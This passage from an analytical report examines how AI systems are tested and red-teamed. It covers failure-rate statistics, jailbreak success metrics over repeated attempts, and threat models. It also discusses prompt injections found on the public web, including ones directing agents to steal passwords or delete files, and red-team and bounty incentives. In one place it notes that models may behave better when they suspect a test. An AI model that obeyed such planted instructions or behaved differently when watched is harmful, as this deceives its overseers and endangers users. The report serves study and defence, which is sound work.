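Averages also hide how unpredictable debug testing can be. In another of their examples, a program has one large failure mode, which causes 1 use in 100 to fail, and five small ones, which each cause 1 in 1,000 to fail. Five debug tests each have an even chance of hitting a different small mode, and a sixth has a 1 percent chance of hitting the large one. Together, these six tests find at least one failure 97 percent of the time, while six operational tests do so 9 percent of the time. But the debug tests bring the failure rate down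 to a target of 1 in 100 only 4 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for the operational tests.

Pizza and Strigini (1998), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs*, extended this by letting the faults vary from one program to the next, and found stronger arguments for operational testing than earlier studies had. But they also note, in favour of debug testing, that a test that finds nothing in one program may still be useful, because it may catch a fault that is common in similar programs.

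### IBM's rare and frequent faults

How much this matters in practice depends on how widely the failure modes vary in frequency. If every fault caused failures equally often, it would make little difference which ones testers found. The best-known evidence comes from a 1984 study by Ed Adams, who traced the failure reports for nine of IBM's most widely used software products. *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) summarised his data by how often a typical user would run into each fault.

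| One user meets the fault about once in | Share of faults | Share of failures users experience |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 16 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 19 months | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The two rarest groups account for 61.6 percent of the faults but 2.9 percent of the failures, while the two most frequent account for 1.4 percent of the faults and 53.7 percent of the failures. The pattern was much the same in all nine products. A tester who chose faults to fix at random would therefore mostly fix problems that hardly any customer would ever notice.

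Cobb and Mills calculate that testing based on expected usage is 21 times as effective at lengthening the time between failures as coverage testing, which aims to exercise every path through the code. They were promoting a development method built on usage testing, and their figure assumes that coverage testing is as likely to find a rare fault as a frequent one, which in the model means that q is the same for every mode. The gap would be smaller if testers had a good sense of what users do, and larger if they tended to look for unusual faults.

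Adams's data also have a selection effect, because they are a field record and contain only faults that some customer met and reported. A fault that strikes each user once in 5,000 years could get into the data because many customers ran the same software, and among 5,000 of them it would strike about once a year. Rarer faults would mostly be missing, so the share of faults that hardly matter was probably even higher than the table suggests.

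### Faults before and after release

Fenton and Ohlsson (2000), in *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system*, examined two releases of a telecommunications switching system, with 140 and 246 modules. Testing uncovered more than 30 times as many faults as the first year of operation did, but the modules that caused trouble in use had mostly shown few or no faults in testing. In the first release, 93 percent of the faults found before release were in modules that showed none afterwards, compared with 77 percent in the second.

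Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, offer an explanation that fits the model well. Testers may have examined and repaired a module with many known faults thoroughly, so n and f were high. A module with few known faults may have been barely tested before customers began to use it heavily. On this view, the number of faults found measures the testers' effort at least as much as the module's quality. Fenton and Neil could not check this because the company had no data on how much testing each module received.

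Two later studies found the reverse. *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić, 2013) reports all three sets of results.

| Study | Share of pre-release faults in modules with none after release |
|---|---|
| Original, two releases | 93%, 77% |
| First replication, three projects | 36%, 29%, 13% |
| Second replication, five releases | 26%, 10%, 3%, 25%, 2% |

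In the replications, the modules with the most faults in testing also tended to have the most afterwards. The studies counted later faults differently. The original study counted faults from the first year of operation, the first replication counted those from the first months, and the second counted only those found in tests at the customer's site. But this difference doesn't make the original finding hold up. As Galinac Grbac and colleagues point out, including faults from actual operation could only lower the percentages in their row, since operation might reveal faults in a module that had looked clean.

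Testing effort remains a plausible reason for the disagreement. Galinac Grbac and colleagues describe another study in which modules that had looked healthy in testing contained 94.4 percent of the faults found in the field. The pattern did not recur in the next project, which had the same experienced developers and tools, and the investigators traced the difference to the effort spent on reviews and tests. Finding more faults in testing can evidently be a sign of either more or fewer faults in the field. The same problem affects comparisons of the number of jailbreaks reported for two AI models, unless the testers made the same effort on both.

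### Where AI systems depart from the model

The calculations above start from a list of failure modes, each with its own q and t. Even for ordinary software, Frankl and colleagues doubt that such a list exists. Programmers identify a fault by the change that removed it, so two teams could fix the same program differently and end up with different lists. Frankl and colleagues therefore worked with sets of inputs whose failures a given change would remove.

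For a language model the boundaries are looser still, because there is often no faulty line of code to correct, and retraining the model changes many behaviours at once. Where the boundaries are drawn also affects the results. Suppose mode B consists of 100 variants, one for each of 100 medicines. If testers find one variant and the fix covers them all, testing prevents about 90 occurrences on average, as before. If the fix covers only the medicine tested, the average drops to 0.9.

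Frankl and colleagues also assume that testers recognise every failure they trigger. Automated graders for AI tests miss some; FAR.AI's missed almost a quarter of real jailbreaks. Random misses at that rate would hardly affect the chance of finding mode A, since 1,000 tests give plenty of other chances to catch it. It would be much worse if a grader missed every failure of a particular kind, such as harmful answers in a language it handles badly, because more tests would not help.

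The chance per use, t, is not fixed either, because it depends on the inputs the system receives. *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (October 2026), a post on the software blog Shape of Code, demonstrates this. AI coding agents had written many versions of a program that decides from radar points whether a missile is approaching, and the original testers had drawn the points evenly from a square. Drawing them instead from distributions with a peak made three of the programs fail up to 3.9 times as often, with no change to their code. A different random seed shifted the number of failures by only 10 to 20 percent. Users of a general-purpose chatbot can change what they ask far more than this, so an operational profile measured in spring may be a poor guide by autumn.

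Attackers make t even less stable. For a jailbreak, t is the share of uses in which someone attempts it, multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. Mode A's rate of one in a billion could mean that one use in 10 million is an attempt and one attempt in 100 works. If someone publishes instructions and attempts become 1,000 times as common, a billion uses will contain about 1,000 successes instead of one. The harm also no longer occurs at random, because an attacker who finds a working prompt will reuse it. And when a developer blocks one technique, some attackers will switch to another, so the formula overstates the harm prevented.

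Finally, a fix may be incomplete or cause new failures. Cobb and Mills report that programmers had introduced the cause of most of the failures Adams traced while trying to fix something else. A fix rate of 90 percent can mean that the developer removes nine failure modes in ten completely, or that it blocks nine tenths of the ways to trigger each one. The expected harm to users who run into a failure by accident is the same in both cases, but the risk from a persistent attacker differs. If a fix lowers the success rate of mode A from 1 in 100 attempts to 1 in 1,000, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts still has a 63 percent chance of getting through.

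## How testers search, and how real attackers and users behave

Whether a test triggers a failure depends on the tester as well as the system. In one exercise at Microsoft, testers asked a model that accepts both images and text for help with illegal activities. The model usually refused when they typed the request, but often complied when they laid the instructions over an image. Anyone who had tested only typed requests would have called the model fairly safe. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes this case and others from more than 80 exercises that the company's red team ran between 2021 and October 2024.

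### What testers assume about attackers

A threat model describes the goals, knowledge and abilities of the attacker a tester imitates. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) set out the possibilities for systems that classify images and other data in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. An attacker may need one particular error, such as a cat labelled as a dog, or may be content with any error. They may know everything about the model (white-box access) or only be able to submit inputs and see the results (black-box access). Some attackers must keep their changes invisible to people, while others can submit anything they like. Who moves first also matters, because a defender who has seen an attack can train the system on examples of it.

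Someone who wants to stream a pay-per-view boxing match illegally has to get past software that recognises copyrighted video, and any misclassification will do. The audience must be able to follow the fight but won't mind obvious cropping or a thick border, and pirates sometimes film a television screen. Gilmer and colleagues found that most papers on defending classifiers against altered inputs assumed instead that the attacker would make a small change to an image the system had classified correctly. A defence that withstands such changes could still fail against a pirate who crops the picture.

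Testers' skills also limit what they find. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, a language model can grade answers for hate speech well enough, but Microsoft's team needed specialists to judge answers about medicine or weapons. Testers without that expertise may trigger a dangerous answer and not recognise it. The team also found that one family of models' refusals carried over surprisingly well from English to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, but this doesn't show how the models behave in languages with less training data.

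People who test only the model cannot find some failures. In an application that processes video, the red team found an outdated software component that let an attacker upload a malicious file and reach internal resources. Prompting the model would not have revealed it. Bounty hunters are further limited to the parts of a system that the programme's rules allow them to attack.

### How repeated attempts raise a success rate

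Papers on jailbreaks usually define the attack success rate as the share of goals the attacker achieves, but they allow different numbers of attempts per goal. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines one comparison that this difference made almost meaningless. The researchers who developed a method called Generation Exploitation had reported that it achieved 89 percent of its goals against a version of Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023, compared with 31 percent for GCG, a well-known rival.

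GCG searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. Its score came from a single response to each request. Generation Exploitation varies settings such as the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Its score came from 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring model then picked the most promising of them.

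As with the chance of discovery, the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

| Chance per attempt (p) | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 1 in 20 | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |

A method that works once in 100 tries would therefore score 1 percent under GCG's rule and 98 percent under the competing method's. Readers can't tell from the two published figures which method is better.

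To find out how much the settings contributed, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under every setting. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 20 percent except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 responses rose as the settings became more random. An extreme case shows how both can be true. If a model always answers two requests in ten and never answers the other eight, both rates are 20 percent. If it instead answers each of the ten requests a fifth of the time, the single-response rate is still 20 percent, but nearly every request will succeed at least once in 49 tries.

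They also sent 160 requests without any jailbreak to the smallest Llama 2 chat model, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83 percent succeeded at least once. In a published comparison of 17 jailbreaks, which also counted the best of about 50 attempts, the top method had scored 88 percent against that model and most of the others less than 60 percent. The two studies used different graders, so the five-point gap means little. Llama 2 is now outdated, but it is still worth comparing new jailbreaks with simple repetition, because one that does no better hasn't been shown to help much.

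Testers may also choose their goals badly. One of the 160 supposedly harmful requests was "What are some tips for successfully using adult dating apps?" Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were fine. Yet the comparison had concluded from a success rate above 80 percent in that category that the models readily violated the policy.

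Graders can distort a comparison between two models even when they are equally accurate on both. Suppose each model gives a harmful answer half the time. On the first, the grader catches 76 percent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 16 percent of harmless ones. On the second, it catches 90 percent and wrongly flags 30 percent. It is right 80 percent of the time on each model, but it reports success rates of 46 and 60 percent. FAR.AI's graders, which missed almost a quarter of real jailbreaks, could have distorted its ranking this way, though differences in grading would hardly explain a result of 63 universal jailbreaks against none.

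The more useful rate depends on who is asking the model. The single-response rate fits someone who asks a medical question once and believes the answer. A criminal who can tell when an answer works, and whose account stays open, can keep trying, so a rate over many attempts fits better. Neither rate measures how often such criminals use the model.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

A gradient shows how a model's output would respond to a small change in each part of its input. An attacker who can compute it doesn't have to guess which pixels or characters to alter. Much academic work on attacks relies on gradients, and for years critics have asked whether any attackers outside a laboratory use them.

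In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues complained that papers on defences mostly studied "toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. They exempted some work on spam, malware and network intrusion, which had started from real adversaries. They asked other researchers who claimed a security benefit to give at least one plausible example of an attacker bound by the rules set in their papers.

The slogan of the dispute, "Real attackers don't compute gradients", is the title of a 2022 paper by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues. They examined 100 web pages that appeared to have evaded a machine-learning detector for phishing pages, which are fake pages used to steal passwords. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the attackers had used simple tricks, such as cropping or masking images and stretching logos. These tricks took some knowledge of how such detectors work but no mathematics.

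According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues were unable to identify an attacker who computes gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites them when it says there is no concrete evidence that anyone has evaded network intrusion detection this way. It also gives two reasons not to expect such evasion: outsiders can't see the internals of a deployed detector and usually can't query it. These reasons are stronger evidence than the lack of known cases, because a successful evasion may go unrecorded.

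Microsoft's red team reached a similar view from its own work. Basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better, because a product usually has several weak points besides the model. Gradient-based methods also need a lot of computing power and, normally, full access to the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that jailbreaks written by hand circulate much more widely on online forums than the character strings GCG produces.

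Gradient attacks may still be useful for testing. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues that an attacker could try many random changes, keep the best one and repeat, which is roughly GCG without the gradient. By this argument, the gradient helps testers find a weakness faster, but others could find it without the gradient. Whether the weakness matters in practice depends on how many tries the slower search needs and whether the system's owner would allow that many.

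### What practitioners report

Surveys of people who build AI systems give some idea of both. For Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, 139 practitioners answered questions about attacks they had witnessed. Twenty-four of them, or 17 percent, said that someone or something had circumvented one of their AI systems. Their descriptions were less dramatic:

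- Five described a recognised type of attack on machine learning.
- Six described data breaches.
- Four described ordinary security problems, such as thieves using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.
- Nine were blank or too vague to classify.

Even among the five, two were reports of errors by self-driving cars that the respondents doubted were intentional. In the clearest case, workers who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and sabotaged the work, either by stalling or by labelling the data wrongly.

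The survey probably attracted people already interested in the subject, since the researchers recruited through their own contacts and online groups, including one for a toolkit on attacks. Nine people they approached declined because they knew too little or found the topic irrelevant. This selection would raise the share of reported attacks, while attacks that nobody noticed would lower it. The survey can't show which effect was larger.

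In a larger survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could do and compared the answers with the assumptions in academic papers. Only 4 percent let outsiders both submit inputs and see the model, as white-box attacks require. About 35 percent allowed the access needed for a black-box attack. The table compares the number of queries outsiders could make with the number that published attacks needed to fool or copy a model.

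| Queries | Practitioners who allow this many | Black-box attacks that fool a model | Attacks that copy a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | | |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 papers | 5 papers |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 papers | 9 papers |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 paper | 16 papers |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | | 10 papers |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | | |
| No answer | 19.1% | | |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that research concentrates on query limits in the middle of the range, where few real systems lie. The mismatch is smaller than it looks, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows a million. Counted this way, such an attack could work against about 24 percent of the systems in the survey.

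Research on poisoning, which corrupts a model's training data, is harder to defend on this point. Thirteen of 16 papers assumed that the attacker could alter between 10 and 30 percent of the data. Only about 7 percent of practitioners said outsiders could access their training data directly. Many took some of their data from public sources, but seldom as large a share as those papers assumed. Both surveys are also dated. The larger one closed in July 2023 and did not target people who worked only with tools like ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about today's AI agents, which routinely read email and web pages from strangers.

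### "Real-world" attacks staged by researchers

Lists of real attacks on AI can mislead readers about how active attackers are. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) reviews eight cases that others had presented as real or practical, most of them from a public catalogue run by the nonprofit MITRE. Three were academic demonstrations: a copied translation model, a patterned sticker on a hat that confused face recognition, and a sound that fooled a system for verifying speakers. In three more, outsiders found a weakness and reported it to the company. One was in the antivirus product Cylance, which passed malicious files as safe if they contained text copied from its list of trusted programs.

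That left two. In one, from 2011, Google accused Microsoft's search engine Bing of copying its results, which Microsoft denied. In the other, fraudsters in China used stolen photos and deepfakes to get past a government tax office's face recognition, and obtained $77 million with fake invoices.

Raff and colleagues also ask whether anyone would want to carry out the demonstrated attacks. The sticker on the hat would draw a guard's attention to someone trying to avoid it. A thief copying a translation service with 100 languages would have to repeat the attack for thousands of language pairs, and might as well build a new service. But the review excluded attacks that relied on human effort alone, such as the Twitter users who taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages. Evidence from phishing suggests that real attackers favour this kind of simple method. The review is therefore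 good evidence that sophisticated attacks were rare in public records, but poor evidence that AI systems faced little abuse.

Training a model to resist attacks often makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs, and whether that loss is worthwhile depends partly on how common attacks are. Raff and colleagues calculate the break-even point for a model with accuracy A when a share p of its inputs are attacks. If every attack fools the ordinary model and all errors do equal harm, the protected model is worth having only if it loses less than A × p in accuracy. For a model that is 95 percent accurate and faces attacks in 1 percent of cases, the limit is 0.95 percentage points. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, the limit falls to about a hundredth of a point. But if each successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the limit rises almost back to 0.95 points, so a low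 attack rate alone doesn't rule out protection.

### Prompt injection on the public web

Prompt injection allows a more current comparison, because anyone can inspect the instructions that attackers plant on web pages. Researchers have repeatedly shown that such instructions can work. In one Microsoft exercise, testers used prompts in a less common language to discover an application's internal functions, planted instructions that made the application write a script to run those functions, and then extracted private user data.

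In April 2026, Google published *AI threats in the wild*, which searched for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive that captures two to three billion web pages a month. Its researchers looked for familiar phrases such as "if you are an AI", used Gemini to classify the results, and checked the remaining ones by hand. Most of the genuine injections were pranks, helpful notes for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business in search results, or attempts to keep AI systems away. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* reported that one injection told visiting assistants to tweet like a baby bird. Another lured them to a page that never finished loading.

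A small number were malicious. Some told an AI agent to send passwords to an email address, and others told it to delete every file on the user's machine. Google judged the deletion commands unlikely to succeed and found few signs that attackers had adopted the data-stealing prompts that security researchers published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. The post gives no counts, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands.

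For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, for 3,963 suspicious phrases. Checking the matches confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. The pages belonged to only 285 hosts (roughly, websites). The researchers found more injections through two search engines for internet-connected machines, bringing the total to 15,387. They sorted these by apparent purpose, and one injection could have several.

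| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system or degrade its output | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 |
| Override instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Site operators placed four fifths of the injections in Common Crawl. The most common wording told the AI system to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues count this as offensive, but many site owners probably see it as self-defence against companies that copy their pages without permission. Many of the apparent attacks in these figures are part of a dispute between publishers and AI companies, a subject that red teams rarely study. About two thirds of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection in that copy.

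The injections seldom worked. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of them on 13 models, asking for a summary of each page in four formats. The models followed the hidden instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 percent. The rate was highest, at 8 percent, when small models read pages as plain text, which removes the clues that an instruction was hidden from human readers. It was 0.6 percent for closed commercial models. Other formats looked safer partly because long pages exceeded some models' capacity, so those models produced no usable summary. In six runs, the model's output included a warning about the injection but still followed it.

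Both searches were better suited to finding crude attacks than clever ones. They started from known phrases, which Khodayari and colleagues took largely from research papers and industry reports, so they could miss an attacker who used original wording. Neither covered private email or most social media. A malicious site can also show its instructions only to AI agents and serve a harmless page to the archive's crawler. Google found few copies of published data-stealing prompts, which is more informative because a phrase search should catch copied wording.

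Even a complete list of injections would not show how much harm they did. Suppose 10,000 pages each contain an injection, and agents obey it 1 percent of the time they read it. They would obey 100 times a year if they read each page once a year, and 3.65 million times if they read each page 100 times a day. Nobody has published how often agents read these pages. Most agents that obeyed would only print random numbers or praise a product, but a single one with access to a company's payment system could do serious damage. To measure harm, investigators would need records of what agents did after reading the pages, which only the agents' developers and users have.

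### Cheaper attempts

Attackers' habits in 2023 or 2025 may not last. Google expects prompt injection to become more common and more sophisticated, because AI agents are becoming more valuable targets and criminals can use their own agents to prepare attacks. The same week, the security company Forcepoint published evidence of injections on real sites, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

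Academic attacks stayed in the laboratory because they took skill to carry out, and an agent that can read a paper and run its code removes much of that barrier. But Google still saw little sophistication in its scans up to February 2026, even though malicious injections had increased.

Attackers can be more dangerous by being more persistent, even if they are no more inventive. An attack that works once in 1,000 tries is unlikely to succeed for someone typing by hand, but an agent that makes 392 attempts has about a one in three chance of succeeding at least once. Testers who want to imitate such an attacker should report the success rate over many attempts and what those attempts cost.

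Attackers may also change their methods as defences improve. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that resource-intensive attacks are rare because most models are easy to jailbreak. If developers block the easy methods, some attackers will give up and others will switch to harder ones. Raff and colleagues likewise expect that if companies strengthen only their ordinary security, attacking their machine learning systems will eventually become the easiest way in. The simple attacks in today's records are therefore weak evidence that defences against complex ones are unnecessary.

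### Users who mean no harm

Most people who use an AI system are not attacking it, so a threat model that assumes an attacker leaves them out. Bullwinkel and colleagues criticise safety research for this omission. They think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when someone works to extract it.

Testing for such accidents takes a different method. To look for gender bias in an image generator, Microsoft's team wrote everyday prompts about a secretary and a boss without giving either one's gender. It ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures, since a single picture of a male boss would not have proved bias. The team has also posed as users in distress, including people who had lost a relative or spoke of harming themselves, in conversations of several turns. It was still working with psychologists and doctors on guidelines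 for what counts as a bad answer.

Testers who play ordinary users still have to choose what those users say, and the system may respond differently to them than to real users. Models sometimes write that a conversation looks like a test. A model may behave better when it identifies a conversation as a possible test, which makes its behaviour in tests a weaker guide to its behaviour in use.

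## What researchers and bounty hunters are rewarded for

What testers look for also depends on what they get in return. Academics need publications, company red-teamers need their managers' approval, and bounty hunters need a company to accept their reports.

### Academic publication

Reviewers decide whether a paper is published, and other researchers decide whether to cite it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examines which topics researchers cover, using 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each paper had at least one author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or one of six leading American universities. A keyword search and then a check with a language model narrowed these to 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 from universities and 383 from companies.

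Strauss and colleagues then searched the titles and abstracts of the whole collection for words linked to eight areas in which they consider AI products risky. They split the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

| Area | University papers | Company papers | Share classed as safety research |
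|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 38% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 28% |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 85% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94% |

Together, these areas account for 6 percent of the universities' papers and 4 percent of the companies'. Strauss and colleagues found no paper on addiction to chatbots or on relationships with them. By then, families were already suing Character.AI, a companion service, alleging that its bots were addictive by design and had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderating or filtering a system's output.

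The figures of 4 and 6 percent are shares of all papers on generative AI, including those that only try to make models more capable. Among safety papers alone, the eight areas make up at most about 16 percent, going by the last column of the table. That is still a small share for areas that include medicine, finance, misinformation and hallucination.

The finding on addiction also depends on the search terms, which included "addictive", "persuasive" and "sycophancy" (excessive agreement with the user). The search would have missed any paper on loneliness or emotional dependence that used none of these terms, and any paper from a university outside the six.

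Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk for the neglect, but they counted topics and did not measure motives. Their figures allow a rough check of one academic reward, citations. If researchers avoided these areas because such work attracts few citations, papers in them should be cited less than others. University papers in the eight areas averaged about 23 citations, compared with 22 for all the universities' papers. For companies, the averages were about 75 and 78. These averages show no sign of a general citation penalty, although a few popular papers can shift them a lot, and university papers on hallucinations and coding errors averaged only 10.

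Access to data may explain more of the difference. A university researcher can test a model but usually can't see what its users experience. Companies have the logs, but they also have legal and commercial reasons not to disclose problems. When Strauss and colleagues had two language models sort the papers on testing and evaluation, only around 15 to 35 percent dealt substantially with systems in use.

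Critics of academic research also say that reviewers prefer new attacks over repeats of old ones, easily scored failures over those that develop slowly, and positive results over negative ones. Published papers can't settle this, because they don't include the papers that reviewers rejected or that researchers never wrote. Strauss and colleagues argue that benchmarks cover only what researchers already know how to measure, because someone has to label every item in advance. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how much it narrows the research.

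### Company red teams

Inside a company, managers decide whether a finding is welcome. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI systems or did closely related work, with the first two interviews serving as pilots. Some worked for technology companies or outsourcing firms, and others for universities or government projects.

Eleven interviewees described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four mentioned testing just before release. At that stage, a trivial flaw is easy to fix, while a flaw in the basic design can delay the product. Testers therefore had a reason to find problems, but not ones large enough to cause a delay.

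One outsourced team broke into the back end of a weather prediction system and paused the sensors that fed it. The team also got the system to generate fake disaster warnings. Managers at first thought they could use the warnings for promotion on social media, but later they were furious and ordered the team to stop. "They want the blue team to win," one tester said, referring to the staff who defend the system. The defenders had no way to repair the flaw. Another tester recalled a boss hinting on the fifth day of an exercise that the defenders should win, to avoid trouble later.

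Rules from outside a company can also narrow the search. A crisis management expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. At a social media company, testers each monitored a set of keywords and discussed nothing beyond the list. A chatbot that gave dangerous advice without using the listed words would pass both tests. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry because it expected regulators to go after the worst.

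Some testers were also expected to find new attacks. One manager told testers to use their imaginations and skip any technique already documented online, because the engineers would have blocked it. If the manager was wrong, a known attack could still work, and these testers would not be checking for it.

Few of the interviewees used research on actual users. When Ren and colleagues asked them whom they were protecting, their answers included people who are easily misled, teenagers, and customers of the company's own shop. One exception was a team working on a therapy chatbot, which contacted test users who showed signs of distress and arranged for a counsellor to follow up. Another tester's team surveyed users and concluded that older people who received false information from an AI weather or disaster alert were unlikely to trust the technology again, which an attack on the model would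 not have revealed.

These interviews can't show how common such pressure is. The sample is small, Ren and colleagues recruited participants through social networks and personal referrals, and more than half had been doing the work for less than a year. A design flaw found a week before release is expensive to fix in any country, but keyword lists compiled by government agencies may matter less elsewhere. Microsoft's red team, for instance, has tested for gender bias and for bad answers to grieving users.

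Some organisers have invited the public to test AI systems, to broaden the pool of testers. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues drew on 26 interviews and attended three public events. Participants test a system that a company has already built, so they can criticise it but have no say in whether or how the company builds it. Singh and colleagues value the events partly as public education. They want evaluations to begin with people's everyday experience of harm, early enough for developers to act on it. Participants also have little control over what happens to their findings, and Feffer and colleagues found that many never become public.

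### What bounties pay for

Bounty programmes publish their rules, so their incentives are easier to examine. OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems that do not count as ordinary security flaws. The comparison here also covers the public bounty policy Anthropic issued in May 2026, Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, and a Google programme from October 2025 described in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. OpenAI's maximum reward comes from a separate SecurityWeek report.

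| Programme | In scope | Normally excluded | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked or harmful AI agents, leaks of company information, ways around account bans | Jailbreaks, breaches of content policy without demonstrable impact | Up to $7,500 |
| Anthropic, public | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations | No general scale in the policy; $100 for some minor reports |
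| Microsoft, Copilot | Security flaws of at least moderate severity | Content issues, prompt injection that affects only the attacker | $250 to $30,000 |
| Google, AI products | Security flaws and abuse | Prompt injection, jailbreaks, alignment issues | Up to $20,000 |

All four companies exclude most cases where a model simply gives a bad answer. Anthropic's public bounty, for instance, pays nothing for hallucinations, although they contributed to many of the incidents that Li and colleagues coded.

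Separate programmes do pay for jailbreaks, mostly those that concern weapons. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of the filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made the model answer all ten of the programme's questions on biology and chemistry. A team that needed several prompts could win $10,000. Outsiders had to apply to take part.

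Conventional security pays better still. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI raised the reward for exceptional critical findings in its separate security bounty to as much as $172,000. That is about 23 times the $7,500 maximum that SecurityWeek reported for the safety programme. Few hunters will ever earn either maximum, so the ratio is a poor guide to typical earnings, but it suggests that a skilled hunter with a free month should spend it on conventional security.

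The company running a bounty programme judges each report, and the rules favour discoveries that are new and well documented. Anthropic pays only the first person to report a flaw, gives a single bounty for several flaws with the same cause, and may close theoretical reports without payment. Microsoft normally excludes flaws that the security community already knows about. It pays $30,000 for a high-quality report of a critical code injection flaw and $10,000 for a low-quality one.

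Reproducibility rules exclude some failures that could do a lot of damage. OpenAI pays for a reported prompt injection only if it works at least half the time. If an attacker plants one with a 10 percent success rate on a page that 10,000 agents read, about 1,000 of them will obey it, but a researcher who reports it can't claim a reward.

Some rare failures are easy to reproduce, however. The chatbot in the earlier example rarely gave a false answer about a medicine. If this is because users rarely ask about the medicine, and the chatbot is wrong every time they do, a tester who knows the question can reproduce the error at will. If users ask often and the chatbot is only occasionally wrong, even a tester who knows the question will struggle to show the error to anyone else.

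### Reporting emotional dependence

Suppose a man talks to a chatbot every night for months, stops seeing his friends, and panics whenever the service goes down. He or his family could report this to any of the four companies, but getting paid for the report would be much harder.

Anthropic excludes problems with the model's responses from its public bounty and asks people to email them to a separate address, with enough detail for staff to replicate them. Microsoft lets people report content problems under the heading "AI derived harm" but does not usually pay for these reports. Google also encourages reports of content problems but excludes them from its reward programme.

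OpenAI has the most flexible rules. It may pay, case by case, for a flaw outside its listed categories if there is a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The man's months of conversation would probably fail that test, because it would be hard to say which message did the damage or what single change would have prevented it.

A tester could submit something narrower, such as evidence that the chatbot pleads with users to stay whenever they say goodnight. That report might qualify, because other people could reproduce the behavior in a few minutes and OpenAI could train the model to stop. But the pleading is at most one cause of the man's dependence, and he might remain just as attached to a chatbot that said goodnight politely.

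### Prize competitions

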